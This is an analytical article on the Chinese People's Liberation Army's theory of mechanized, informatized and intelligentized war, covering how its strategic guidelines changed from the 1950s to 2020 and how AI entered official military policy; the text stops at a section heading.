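# From mechanization to informatization to intelligentization: the PLA's three-stage theory of war

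## The three stages and how the PLA sets its strategy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, describes modern war as a series of stages, each led by one kind of technology: engines and other machines in mechanized war, computers and networks in informatized war, and artificial intelligence in intelligentized war, which PLA writers see arriving now. The PLA also uses these terms for the changes it wants to make to its own forces. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* dates the goal of mechanizing the force to the 1950s and that of informatizing it to the end of the twentieth century. The PLA added intelligentization in 2020.

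### The three terms

Chinese forms all three words with the suffix *hua*, which works much like the English "-ization".

Mechanization (*jixiehua*, 机械化) means equipping and organizing an army around engines, armour, aircraft, ships and other machines. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (飯田, 2020), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reports the explanation given in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The textbook divides war into matter, energy and information. In mechanized war, an army wins with matter and energy, by physically destroying the enemy's people and equipment.

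Informatization (*xinxihua*, 信息化) means applying information technology to all military activity, so that sensors, commanders and weapons share a network. Some translators write "informationization" and "informationized war" instead of "informatization" and "informatized war". *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a RAND Corporation report by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, quotes the 2013 textbook as calling computer networks "the nerve centers of modern military forces". Informatizing a force therefore requires connecting its parts as well as buying computers.

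Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*, 智能化) means applying artificial intelligence to military activity, so that machines share in perceiving, deciding and acting. *Zhineng*, "intelligence", is also the second half of the Chinese term for AI. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, a PLA Daily article on how intelligentized war changes military thinking, 张 and 孟 (2026) describe a war in which AI and other advanced technologies are used in every part of operations. They expect people to judge quality and machines to handle quantity. 飯田 found much the same expectation in earlier PLA writing, where commanders and AI decide together and each makes up for the other's weaknesses. But those writers expected unmanned systems to do most of the fighting at the front, while people moved back to strategy and command.

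An invented example of a heavy gun may make the differences clearer. Mechanization mounts the gun on a tracked vehicle with an engine, so the crew can drive it forty kilometres in a night. They still fire at what they can see, or at what a nearby observer describes by radio. Informatization keeps the same barrel and shell but links the gun to a distant sensor, such as a drone. The target's coordinates reach the gun's computer in seconds, and a headquarters looking at the same picture can assign the target to any gun in range. Someone still has to study the drone's images, decide which blur is a tank and choose the gun. With intelligentization, software searches the images from many sensors, picks out likely targets, ranks them and assigns each to a gun. An officer approves the plan or has set its limits beforehand.

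That last step is close to what PLA authors have in mind. 张 (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a PLA Daily commentary on racing ahead in intelligentization, lists developments now reshaping war, including the deep involvement of algorithms in assigning fire.

The final version of the gun still needs its engine, and its software would have nothing to search without the network. PLA theorists build on this dependence of later stages on earlier ones. 王 (2024), in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑*, a paper from the National University of Defense Technology, argues that each age produces the technology that later overcomes its limits. In this account, the mechanized age produced the computer, which carried development past the limits of machines, and the informatized age produced AI, which will carry it past the limits of networks. The argument concerns where technologies come from and leaves open whether every army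 has to go through the stages in the same order.

### Forms of war and Engels's premise

The three stages are based on a more general concept, the "form of war" (*zhanzheng xingtai*). *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* (王, 白 and 袁, 2019), a PLA Daily article on how to design for future wars, defines it as the shape war takes in a historical period, marked mainly by the technology of the main weapons. A siege or an amphibious landing is not a form of war in this sense, since either can occur in several periods.

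The article also gives a test for when a new form of war has arrived. Equipment, the way armies organize their forces and the way they use them in combat must all have changed in succession. A qualitative change in equipment is decisive, while the other two changes follow from it and serve only as supporting evidence. By this test, mechanized war required more than the engine under the imaginary gun; armies also had to create armoured formations and learn to fight with them.

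The three stages are the end of a longer list. The same authors begin with war fought with "cold weapons" such as blades, followed by "hot weapons", which use gunpowder, and then mechanized and informatized war. Their list ended there in 2019, when they described a move towards the advanced stage of informatized war, with intelligentized features growing clearer. 謝 (2020), in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, an article in a Taiwanese air force journal, reports that the PLA treats intelligentized war as a fifth generation in its own right. So it was not obvious, even to people inside the tradition, whether AI would open a new stage or only finish the previous one. 飯田 notes a conditional answer in the PLA debate, that the change could prove revolutionary depending on how far AI develops.

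The reason for putting equipment first is Marxist. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), a PLA Daily (解放军报) article on the course of military intelligentization, opens with a remark by Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator. Engels said that once armies can use a technical advance and have begun to use it, it almost forcibly changes the way they fight, often against their commanders' will.

If Engels was right, an army cannot choose the form of war. It has to find out what that form is, and if it finds out late, it will prepare for the wrong war. This explains the urgency in PLA writing on the subject. 张 calls preparation for intelligentized war a compulsory exam question that goes to whoever answers fastest. However, neither Engels's remark nor the commentary gives a timetable. The commentary says only that forms of war never evolve at an even pace and that some force may suddenly push them into a new dimension.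 It also complains that some units have received new equipment but still command by old habits, using intelligentized platforms with the mindset of mechanized war. That complaint is somewhat at odds with the idea that equipment forces the change.

### From a form of war to a strategy

An army needs more than a theory of war to decide whom to prepare against and where. Burke and colleagues describe a hierarchy of Chinese military thought that links the theory to these decisions. At the top is the Party's military theory, which each new leader extends and which includes the leadership's view of the changing form of war. Strategy comes below it, followed by the operational concepts and doctrine that commanders use.

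The Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA, sets out its strategy in a document called the strategic guideline (*zhanlüe fangzhen*). *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel 2018), the main study of these documents in English, counts nine between 1949 and 2014 and classes only those of 1956, 1980 and 1993 as major changes. The nearest American equivalent is probably the National Military Strategy, but in an interview for *Jaw-Jaw* (Fravel and Carson 2019), Fravel resisted a close parallel because the PLA belongs to a party, and the Party makes military strategy much as it makes its other policies.

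A guideline has four parts, in which the CMC identifies the strategic opponent, the "primary strategic direction" (the region that will decide the conflict), the "basis of preparations for military struggle", and the general principles for using force. The table gives Fravel's summaries of two of the guidelines, with the main form of operations in place of the general principles.

| | 1956 | 1980 |
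|---|---|---|
| Opponent | United States | Soviet Union |
| Primary direction | Northeast | North-central |
| Basis of preparations | American amphibious assault | Soviet armoured and airborne assault |
| Main form of operations | Positional defence with mobile offence | Positional warfare from fixed defences |

Fravel suggests that the basis of preparations is perhaps the core of the document. Here the CMC states what kind of war the PLA must be ready to fight, and the requirements for doctrine, force structure and training follow from that. A theory about forms of war can also enter national strategy here. This did not really happen in 1956 or 1980, when the CMC specified an invasion by a particular enemy. It began to specify a kind of warfare defined by technology only in 1993.

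Senior officers do most of the drafting of the PLA's strategy. In May 1980 Yang Dezhi, the chief of the general staff, proposed a seminar on the opening phase of a future war. By August a small group under Yang had decided to drop "luring the enemy in deep", Mao Zedong's strategy of letting an invader advance and then wearing him down. The group consulted the PLA's surviving marshals, and more than a hundred officers debated the change at the seminar. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's paramount leader, approved it at the end of the seminar.

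The years before that seminar show that strategy can be only loosely tied to how wars are fought. Soviet divisions had threatened China's northern border since 1969, and the Arab-Israeli War of 1973 had shown how fast and lethal armoured attacks had become. Fravel attributes the long delay in changing strategy to divisions in the Party leadership during and after the Cultural Revolution, which kept the generals from rewriting it. The existing strategy, luring in deep, had come from Mao's intervention in 1964. Most historians explain that intervention by growing foreign threats, but Fravel argues that by mid-1964 those threats had mostly eased or had yet to appear. He argues that Mao wanted to use the strategy against rivals in the Party, which would mean it owed very little to any view of modern war.

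### Three uses of one vocabulary

The PLA uses the same words for war, for strategy and for its own modernization, so the three are easy to confuse. "War is becoming informatized" is a claim about the world, and its truth doesn't depend on what China does. "Prepare to win informatized local wars", the formula of the 2014 guideline, is a strategy, which may be wise or unwise and which the CMC can replace. "Informatize the force" is a modernization programme, which the PLA can complete on time or late. Such programmes tend to have target dates; in 2017, for example, Xi Jinping, the Party leader, called on the PLA to complete its modernization by 2035.

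The three need not move together. An army can conclude that informatized war has arrived, and adopt a strategy for fighting it, before many of its own units are mechanized. Something like this happened to the PLA. In a 2019 article printed on the same newspaper page as the one by Wang and colleagues, Hu Jian, who had long worked on exercises and training, wrote that the PLA had never fought a typical mechanized war. Hu added that its organization and command system were still moving from mechanization to informatization. By then, the CMC had been issuing guidelines about informatized conditions for fifteen years.

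### Mechanization and the PLA before 1991

When the PLA took up mechanization in the 1950s, it had little to build on. It had come out of the civil war as a collection of field armies, each with its own training methods and whatever Japanese, Soviet or American equipment it had captured, as Fravel and Carson recount. In Korea, Chinese troops suffered heavily from American artillery and their own lack of air power. By one estimate that Fravel cites, as many as ten Chinese soldiers died for every American killed. Nuclear weapons gave the generals another reason to want vehicles, because troops would have to respond quickly after a strike.

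Defence minister Peng Dehuai's 1956 guideline called for a forward defence of the coast against an American landing. It required infantry, artillery and armour to fight together as new equipment became available. The air force and navy grew from almost nothing in 1950 to 18 per cent of the PLA's personnel in 1958, but armoured troops made up only 2.3 per cent.

The strategy of luring the enemy in deep then removed much of the pressure to modernize, since it relied on the mobile and guerrilla warfare of the 1930s. A 1975 warning by General Su Yu shows how far the PLA had fallen behind. He said that soldiers' methods for attacking a tank by hand, such as "gouging eyes", or throwing grenades through its sight openings, would not stop modern Soviet armour. Burke and colleagues describe the force that invaded Vietnam in 1979 as centred on ground troops and technologically unsophisticated.

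The 1980 guideline returned the PLA to forward defence, this time against a Soviet invasion. The PLA was to hold the invaders at layered fixed positions long enough for the country to mobilize. To do this, it merged infantry, tank and artillery units into combined-arms "group armies". It also shrank from more than 6 million soldiers in 1979 to 3.2 million in 1987, in three rounds of cuts.

In 1985 Deng judged that the danger of total war had receded, and the PLA turned from preparing for an invasion towards local wars, meaning wars limited in area and aims. Accounts differ on when this became strategy. Burke and colleagues list a guideline on local war for 1985, while Fravel finds that the CMC changed only its approach to building the force that year and adopted a new guideline in December 1988. Fravel's account is probably safer to rely on because it gives more detail on the decision.

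The 1988 guideline made "dealing with local wars and military conflicts" the basis of preparations. It did not specify how the PLA would fight such wars or what forces it would need, and Fravel's summary of it lists no opponent or primary direction. The guideline was still China's military strategy in January 1991, when the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq.

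## From the Gulf War to informatization, 1991 to 2014

Signs that the PLA would struggle in a local war appeared even before the CMC adopted the 1988 guideline. Lai (2016), in *China's Post-Cold War Challenges and the Birth of its Current Military Strategy*, describes a clash with Vietnam over a South China Sea atoll in March 1988. Chinese warships overwhelmed a small Vietnamese flotilla in minutes but had to leave immediately, because Vietnamese fighter-bombers could reach the atoll and Chinese land-based fighters could not. Analysts in China's defence industry had also studied the air attacks of the 1980s, including the American raid on Libya, and warned that surface-to-air missiles were rapidly becoming less effective against aircraft.

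### The study of the Gulf War

Iraq's defeat made such warnings hard to ignore. Iraqi air defences used Soviet technology from the 1960s and 1970s, and much of the PLA's equipment was older. Chinese specialists traced Iraq's collapse to the start of the war, when jamming, cruise missiles and stealth aircraft knocked out the system that connected Iraq's commanders, radars and missile batteries. After that, Iraq could not organize a national air defence.

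In early March 1991, days after the fighting ended, the CMC ordered the whole army to study the war. According to Fravel, the CMC concluded in the meetings that followed that high technology had changed how armies fight and was becoming decisive, that China would probably face this kind of war, and that it was badly unprepared. Jiang Zemin, the Party leader and CMC chairman, said in June 1991 that the PLA lagged far behind in equipment and that some of the gaps were growing.

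Jiang later took some of the credit for the study. In a speech to the CMC, published in English as *Informationize the Army* (2002), he said that he had suggested research conferences on the war, attended them and concluded that war was becoming high-tech. He did attend discussions in June 1991, and as an electrical engineer and former minister of electronics he could follow them. But in Lai's account he mostly repeated the specialists' opinions, though he emphasized electronic warfare more. Unlike them, he wanted offensive weapons as well as better air defences.

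In its report on the Gulf War, the General Staff Department, which did much of the CMC's staff work, urged more research on military strategy. In January 1992 it sent the CMC a second report, on China's security situation, to help the commission choose the right strategy.

Even so, the CMC waited another year. Fravel attributes the delay to divisions in the Party after troops crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. Party leaders fought over economic reform, while the PLA focused on proving its loyalty. Investigators found that 111 officers had breached discipline, and the PLA court-martialled 21, including a general who had refused to carry out martial law. Yang Baibing, the PLA's chief political officer, and his half-brother Yang Shangkun reshuffled senior posts and fell out with more professionally minded commanders. Deng Xiaoping won the argument over reform in 1992, and both brothers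 lost their military posts at the Party congress that October.

### The guideline of January 1993

In November 1992 Jiang told the PLA that it needed a new strategy. Zhang Zhen, a 78-year-old general whom Deng had just made a vice-chairman of the CMC, took charge of the work. He gave the drafting to Zhang Wannian, the new chief of the general staff. Zhang Wannian's working group set out to determine whom the PLA would fight, where, what the character of the war would be, and how to fight it. These four questions correspond closely to the four parts of a strategic guideline.

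Senior officers discussed the answers at a symposium in Beijing on 4 and 5 December. They agreed that the PLA should prepare for high-technology local wars, and Zhang Zhen named the Gulf War as the representative example. They also kept some old principles, such as striking only after the enemy has struck and using inferior equipment to defeat a better-armed opponent. Zhang Wannian said the PLA also needed "fists", which were mobile naval, air and missile forces that it could send quickly to a crisis, and "assassin's maces", a few advanced weapons that could subdue a stronger enemy.

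Zhang Wannian's group finished its report on 31 December 1992, and Jiang based his 13 January 1993 speech to the CMC on it. The PLA was now to prepare for "winning local wars that might occur under modern especially high-technology conditions". Jiang said that the main purpose was to prevent a major incident of Taiwanese independence, and Fravel accordingly lists Taiwan as the opponent and the southeast as the primary direction. Liu Huaqing, the other CMC vice-chairman, later described the change as a move from long defensive battles in the interior to short, mobile operations on the coasts and borders, with a larger role for the navy and air force.

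Liu's memoir, however, leaves out the December symposium and traces the strategy to an earlier General Staff proposal. According to Liu, the CMC discussed the proposal under Yang Shangkun and reached a kind of consensus, but for secrecy Yang shared the new guideline only as far down as the headquarters of the military regions. Zhang Wannian also acknowledged that he had not started from scratch. The two Zhangs may therefore have completed a strategy that other generals had already partly agreed on.

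Extensive reforms followed. In January 1999 the CMC issued new operations regulations and seven campaign outlines, all written around joint operations, in which the services fight together under one plan. Two rounds of cuts, beginning in 1997 and 2003, removed 700,000 soldiers. The ground forces shrank by 19 per cent and the navy and air force by 11 per cent each, and many army divisions became smaller brigades. The PLA also created a General Armaments Department in 1998 to improve the design and purchase of weapons, and issued new training programmes in 1995 and 2001.

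Outsiders could learn little about the decision behind these reforms, since Jiang's speech was not published until 2006. In 1994 and 1995, officers at the Academy of Military Science told Dennis Blasko, a former American assistant army attaché in Beijing, that the PLA had no formal "doctrine of local war". This was probably true in a narrow sense, because the CMC had adopted a strategy for local war, but the detailed doctrine for commanders did not appear for another four years.

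### The revolution in military affairs

The CMC's 1993 phrase, "high-technology conditions", covered everything from stealth aircraft to satellites. The PLA took the more specific idea that information technology mattered most largely from a foreign debate about a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA). According to the RMA thesis, new technology can abruptly change how wars are won, but only when an army also changes its doctrine and organization. For example, if an army buys guided missiles but keeps a slow headquarters, its targets will often move before it can fire.

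The thesis began in the Soviet Union. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff from 1977 to 1984, and officers around him argued that sensors, computers and precise conventional weapons were producing a "military-technical revolution". Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, took up their work and gave more weight to doctrine and organization. The Gulf War then seemed to many Americans to confirm the thesis.

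PLA writers were well placed to adopt the idea of a revolution in military affairs (RMA). Chinese military science, like its Soviet counterpart, required strategists to forecast how war would change and to look for revolutionary breaks. General Mi Zhenyu had discussed the subject in a 1988 book, and Zhang Zhen had his staff at the PLA's National Defense University study the RMA after the Gulf War. Interest rose sharply in 1995, when the PLA's newspaper began printing articles on it almost weekly and a national conference discussed it.

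Chang (1995), in *The Revolution in Military Affairs*, puts electronic information technology at the centre of the revolution and expects twenty-first-century battles to revolve around the use of information. General Wang Pufeng, who quoted Marshall, turned the thesis into three missions for the PLA: strategic reconnaissance and warning, a battlefield network joining all the services, and long-range precision strikes. Wang admitted that the PLA's information technology would remain inferior for quite some time, but argued that those who recognized the revolution first would rise quickly, while latecomers would be dragged into it anyway. His argument is close to Engels's premise about technology and war.

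These writers were a minority. RSIS's *Chinese views on the implications of 11 September for warfighting* (2002), a commentary by Nan Li, divides the Chinese debate into three schools. The "people's war" school was strongest among political commissars and the officers responsible for militia and reserves. Its members still planned to defeat an invasion of China through a long war and mass mobilization. The "local war" school came mainly from the command and staff departments and expected short wars near China's borders. The RMA school was based in research institutes and armaments departments. Its members worried about an enemy with satellites, stealth aircraft and precision missiles, and wanted to paralyse it by attacking its networks.

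In the late 1990s probably about 80 per cent of the PLA was best suited to people's war, the first school's position, with weapons designed in the 1950s and 1960s, and perhaps 15 per cent to local war. No senior leader had yet endorsed the RMA school. PLA writers disagreed throughout the decade about which war to expect, which is not apparent from the later history's orderly passage from one form of war to the next.

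Li thought the American campaign in Afghanistan in 2001 would strengthen both the local-war and the RMA schools. Many Chinese analysts admired how American forces found small moving targets and passed their positions to distant aircraft. Information technology was central to both copying and disrupting these methods. The PLA could try to copy them in a war with a weaker neighbour, but if the United States intervened, the PLA would have to disrupt them, for example by destroying radars or interfering with satellites.

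### From high technology to informatization

By then the PLA's leaders had begun to adopt the RMA school's main claim. They paid particular attention to NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999. Fu Quanyou, the chief of the general staff, said in February 2000 that the campaign's most important feature was the integrated use of all services on land, at sea, in the air, in space and across the electromagnetic spectrum. Weaker armies could also take some comfort from Kosovo, since Fravel notes that simple measures such as camouflaging tanks seemed to make precision weapons less effective. In December 2000 Jiang called informatization the main characteristic of high-technology war.

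Jiang stated the full sequence in his speech to the CMC on 27 December 2002. He said the form of war was changing from mechanized war to informatized war. He expected informatized weapons to become the key to combat power, and armies to fight more often at a distance and without fixed front lines. He also expected battles to become contests between whole systems of forces, and space to become the new strategic high ground.

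Jiang also reinterpreted the 1993 decision. He now said that it had been, in substance, a shift from preparing for industrial-age war to preparing for information-age war, and that it had begun the PLA's own move from mechanization to informatization. But in the same speech he said that informatization had been recognized as the essence of high-technology war only in 1998. If so, the CMC could hardly have thought of its 1993 decision as a choice of informatization. It had decided to prepare for something like the Gulf War, and Jiang later fitted that decision into a sequence of stages.

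PLA Daily's *Push forward military changes* (2003), a commentary on a speech that Jiang gave to PLA delegates in March 2003, gives a reason for treating information technology as the essence of high-technology war, even though such war also depends on better engines, explosives and materials. The PLA usually divides war into matter, energy and information, and the commentary adds that information technology controls the flow of the first two. A cruise missile, for instance, delivers matter and energy, but is of little use without the target's position. The commentary therefore urges the PLA to speed up informatization before it has finished mechanizing.

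The American invasion of Iraq began that same month. PLA Daily's *Look at the sweeping global military changes* (2003) called the Gulf War only the beginning of high-tech war and the Iraq War a "swift and violent tide of information war". The PLA's new theory predated the invasion, as Jiang had announced the passage to informatized war three months earlier. According to NIDS (2004), the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, the war let the PLA reconfirm its course of combining informatization with mechanization. Jiang was still pressing that course in November, when he told a conference on military academies that the army must be able to win an information war, according to Xinhua's *Jiang Zemin calls for further military reform* (2003).

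The theory entered national strategy in June 2004, at an enlarged meeting of the CMC. According to China Brief's *China's New Military Strategy*, "under the conditions of informationization" replaced "under modern especially high-technology conditions", and the rest of the formula, about winning local wars, stayed the same. Jiang explained that informatized warfare was the basic characteristic of high-technology warfare and would become the basic form of war in the twenty-first century.

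The main form of operations also changed, from joint operations to "integrated joint operations". A joint plan can simply divide the work among the services, while integrated joint operations require them to share information over networks and act as a single system. *China's Emerging National Defense Strategy* (You 2004) describes a PLA that still had no unified system for command, communications and intelligence. The PLA had been trying to improve its individual ships, aircraft and tanks, but now considered connecting them more important and hoped this would add combat power more cheaply than buying more of them. In You's account, the PLA saw intelligentization as the last phase of this process.

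The practical results were mixed. In September 2004 the commanders of the navy, air force and missile force joined the Central Military Commission, which weakened the army's dominance. A new training programme took effect in 2009. The PLA began drafting new combat regulations and twelve joint campaign outlines but never issued them.

You's article dates the new strategy to 2002 instead of 2004, probably because of what was public at the time. It appeared in November 2004, a month before the government first mentioned the new guideline openly. Jiang had been promoting informatization for some time by then, but in December 2002 he still defended the 1993 formula as completely correct. The new thinking can reasonably be dated to 2002, but the guideline dates from June 2004.

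The public announcement came in *China's National Defense in 2004* (2004), the defence white paper, which China Daily published in English. It gives the PLA the aims of "building an informationalized force and winning an informationalized war", a phrase that combines the modernization programme with the strategy. The same chapter reports a cut of 200,000 troops by the end of 2005, to leave a force of 2.3 million.

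### The revision of 2014

Ten years later the CMC shortened the formula by removing the four Chinese characters that mean "under the conditions of", so "local wars under the conditions of informationization" became "informationized local wars". A researcher at the Academy of Military Science explained that information had been an important condition of war and now played the dominant role. The CMC also gave more weight to conflict at sea.

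The CMC did not announce when it made the change. China Brief infers that it was in the summer of 2014, because 38 of the 50 appearances of the new phrase in the PLA's newspaper came after the middle of August that year.

The government's 2015 white paper justified the revision by saying that the form of war was moving faster towards informatization. Fravel finds no significant shift in warfare between 2004 and 2014, and suggests that the new guideline was meant to provide a rationale for reorganizing the PLA. Xi Jinping had said in 2013 that the PLA still had not solved the problem of joint command. He was planning to replace seven military regions with five theatre commands, break up the four general departments and cut 300,000 troops. If Fravel is right, the theory of war in this case followed from the modernization programme.

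### Explaining the changes

The table compares the four guidelines, with Fravel's grading of each change.

| Year | War to prepare for | Main form of operations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Local wars and military conflicts | Not specified | Minor |
| 1993 | Local wars under high-technology conditions | Joint operations | Major |
| 2004 | Local wars under informatized conditions | Integrated joint operations | Minor |
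| 2014 | Informatized local wars | Integrated joint operations | Minor |

According to Fravel, China makes a major change in military strategy when two conditions are met. A recent war involving a great power, or a client using its weapons, must have revealed a significant shift in how wars are fought, and the Party must be united enough to leave strategy to its generals. The CMC makes only minor adjustments when the Party is united but warfare has not shifted significantly, and no real change when warfare has shifted but the Party is divided. The Gulf War met the first condition in 1991, and the settlement of October 1992 met the second. The generals then needed less than three months to produce a new strategy.

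A sense of threat seems to explain only part of China's change in strategy. Fravel points out that in 1993 Chinese leaders thought their regional security was the best it had ever been. In Lai's darker account, the Soviet collapse had left China alone with the United States, Washington had just agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, and Jiang wanted a strategy of his own to consolidate his power. These pressures help to explain why the PLA prepared for a war over Taiwan, but the Gulf War seems to explain better why the CMC defined that war by its technology. Liu Huaqing's memoir is harder to reconcile with Fravel's argument, because it suggests that the generals had reached some agreement while the Party was still divided. However, they had not issued the result to the whole army.

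Fravel's grades don't match the PLA's stages. In the stage theory, the main break is the shift from mechanized to informatized war, and the CMC wrote informatization into its strategy in 2004. Fravel grades changes by how far the PLA had to alter its doctrine, organization and training, and by that measure the main break came in 1993, before the CMC had named an informatized stage. His grade for 2004 is less certain because the evidence is thinner. Jiang's reinterpretation would remove the mismatch by treating 1993 as the start of informatization, but by his own dating the CMC's leaders did not yet have that idea.

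## How intelligentization became the third stage

The PLA used the word "intelligentization" long before its theory of war had a third stage. In You's 2004 account of the new strategy, informatization had three phases: digitalization, systems integration and, last, intelligentization. At the time, the PLA had not fully entered the digitalization phase, although it was already working on networks.

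Eleven years later, Major General Wang Kebin, who directed the General Staff Department's work on informatization, listed the phases in almost the same order. He wrote in a PLA journal in 2015 that China's "information revolution" was passing through digitalization, then "networkization", then intelligentization. Kania (2017) cites Wang's list in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* and explains the last phase as the ability to process and use information at scale and at machine speed. But Kania also calls intelligentized warfare a stage beyond informatization, so by 2017 intelligentization could mean either the latest phase of the information revolution or the stage after informatization.

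The difference affects when an army can say it has completed informatization. In Wang's scheme, software that sorts a drone's images and identifies tanks is the last part of informatization, so an army without it is only partly informatized. If intelligentization is a separate stage, the same software belongs to that stage. Informatization then ends earlier, with the network, and the PLA can hope to complete it without AI.

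### From a phase to a revolution

On 28 January 2016, PLA Daily published Pang Hongliang's article "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn". In PLA theory a revolution is a break between periods, so Pang was claiming much more for AI than Wang had a year earlier.

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, took up the idea in March 2017. He said the world was entering "the era of intelligentization" and that AI would change how armies organize, equip themselves and fight. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned. Liu had far more authority than a newspaper contributor because his commission advised the PLA's leaders on technology.

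Kania traces this thinking to American programmes and a board game. PLA researchers closely followed the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, which aimed to preserve its lead over China and Russia with AI, robotics and human-machine teams. They also studied Deep Green, a project from the 2000s at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its designers wanted software that would predict how a battle might develop and help a commander compare options during the fighting.

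In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. The PLA held workshops on the match, and in early April *China Military Science* published a summary of one of them. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and PLA strategists took the result as proof that a machine could do the kind of complex analysis that command requires. Pang's article came out several weeks before the match, so AlphaGo cannot have started the discussion. The match probably persuaded senior officers of what specialists already believed.

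The PLA had reached its earlier conclusions about high technology by studying a war, but it had no example of one army using AI to defeat another. Go is also weak evidence about combat, because both players see the whole board and neither can interfere with the other's view.

Intelligentization also appealed to Chinese officers as a chance to catch up. In *用智能化应对网络空间战*, an undated Global Times article on answering cyber warfare with intelligentization, Li (李) calls the United States the front-runner in intelligentized war but urges the PLA to "overtake on the bend". Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, was more cautious in November 2020, saying in Pekingnology's translation that the PLA's technological gap was smaller this time than in earlier revolutions, which the West had led. You's 2004 account describes a similar hope, when the PLA wanted to learn from American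 experience and skip some phases of informatization.

Kania suggests that AI might also appeal to PLA leaders who distrust their subordinates' judgement. PLA commanders tend to keep decisions at high levels, and some use modern communications to bypass the chain of command and direct small units themselves. In 2017, however, the PLA was still speculating about AI and running early experiments.

The new meaning nevertheless spread quickly. According to 飯田, Chinese writers still treated informatized war as the war of the future around 2010, but by 2020 there was a lively debate on intelligentized war.

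### The official texts

Party and government documents adopted the term "intelligentization" over about three years. *中國大陸「機械化信息化智能化融合發展」之研究* (莊, 陳 and 徐, 2022), a Taiwanese air force journal article on the three-part policy, collects the documents' Chinese wording up to 2020. The table adds two later documents.

| Date | Document | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress | "speed up the development of military intelligentization" |
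| July 2019 | Defence white paper | intelligentized war is "beginning to show" |
| July 2020 | Xi's remarks to a Politburo study session | "speed up the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization" |
| November 2020 | Proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan | Same wording as July 2020 |
| October 2022 | Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress | "informatized and intelligentized war" |
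| October 2025 | Proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan | Same wording as July 2020 |

In a 2017 report, Xi gave an instruction about modernization and set targets for 2020. By then the PLA was to have basically completed mechanization and made major progress in informatization, but he set no targets for intelligentization.

The 2019 white paper stated that the form of war was evolving faster towards informatized war, while intelligentized war was *chuxian duanni* (初现端倪), an idiom for the first visible signs of something. It therefore described the second stage as still arriving, five years after the CMC had made "informatized local wars" the basis of its preparations.

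Xi joined the three terms into one policy on 30 July 2020, when he addressed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, at a study session on military modernization. Intelligentization became official policy alongside the two older goals when the Central Committee included the combined phrase in its proposal for the next Five-Year Plan, which it adopted in October and published on 3 November.

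Readers of the official English reports could easily have missed that the PLA was adding a term to its theory of war. Xinhua's *Xi stresses modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020), the state news agency's report on the July session, leaves out the three-part phrase. In November, the agency's *China to accelerate modernization of national defense, armed forces* (2020) translated the phrase as a call for "a mechanized, informationized and smart military", but "smart" is not recognizable as a new term in the theory.

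At the 2022 Congress Xi kept the policy of integrated development and told the PLA to study the characteristics and laws of "informatized and intelligentized war". He combined the two stages as if they were one kind of war, which leaves open whether intelligentization has replaced informatization.

Officials took longer to include the policy in their public explanation of the defence budget. On 10 March 2026 Zhang Xiaogang, the spokesman for the military delegation to China's legislature, named intelligentization as a spending priority together with mechanization and informatization. This was the first time, according to 郭 (2026) in *国防支出首提"智能化"*, a Global Times report on the announcement. The PLA had certainly paid for AI before then, so the change was in how it presented the budget. Zhang Junshe, a military expert whom 郭 interviewed, said that intelligentization had "only just started",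 almost the same words Wu Zhizhong had used in November 2020.

### Xu Qiliang's three steps

General Xu Qiliang, then a vice-chairman of the CMC, traced the policy's history in a People's Daily article on 26 November 2020. He wrote that the PLA's goal in the 1950s was mainly mechanization, and that from the 1990s it set out to build an informatized army and win an informatized war. Xi, he wrote, had now seen where technology was heading and called for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.

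Xu's history is broadly right about the PLA's modernization goals, but it makes the decisions look much tidier than they were. Xu dated the second step to the 1990s, following Jiang's later reinterpretation of the 1993 guideline. He left out the years when the PLA's strategy was to lure the enemy in deep and mechanization stalled. He also didn't mention that PLA writers had treated intelligentization as the end of the second step for more than a decade.

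Xu then described mechanization as the base, informatization as the lead and intelligentization as the direction. The government had already called mechanization the base and informatization the lead in its 2004 and 2006 white papers, as 莊 and colleagues show. In 2010 it also called for the "organic integration" of the two. The 2020 policy kept this formula and added intelligentization at the end. Informatization therefore still leads, even though intelligentization has become a separate stage.

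Some accounts give AI a larger role than Xu did. 莊 and colleagues, summarizing other PLA articles, call intelligentization the "core" of the three. In *Chinese general*, China Daily's English report on Xu's article, Zhao (2020) writes that Xu described intelligent technologies as a defining factor in modern warfare. In Pekingnology's translation, Xu writes only that modern war is becoming more informatized and shows growing intelligent features.

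PLA writers soon tried to work out what integration would require. An article in PLA Daily on 1 December 2020 argued that machines had become too complex to design and control easily, while networks were producing more data than people could turn into useful information. It called for AI to relieve both problems. It proposed upgrading unmanned vehicles step by step, from direct human control through human assistance and human authorization to full autonomy, and converting some old weapons for remote operation.

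A week later, the newspaper printed principles for carrying out the policy. They included warnings that the three programmes could compete for money and attention, reducing their combined benefit, and that weak mechanization would hold back the other two. The advice was to estimate which programme would add most to the PLA's combat power and fund that one first. This is harder to follow than Xu's formula, because the formula does not specify which programme to fund next.

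### The strategic guideline of 2019

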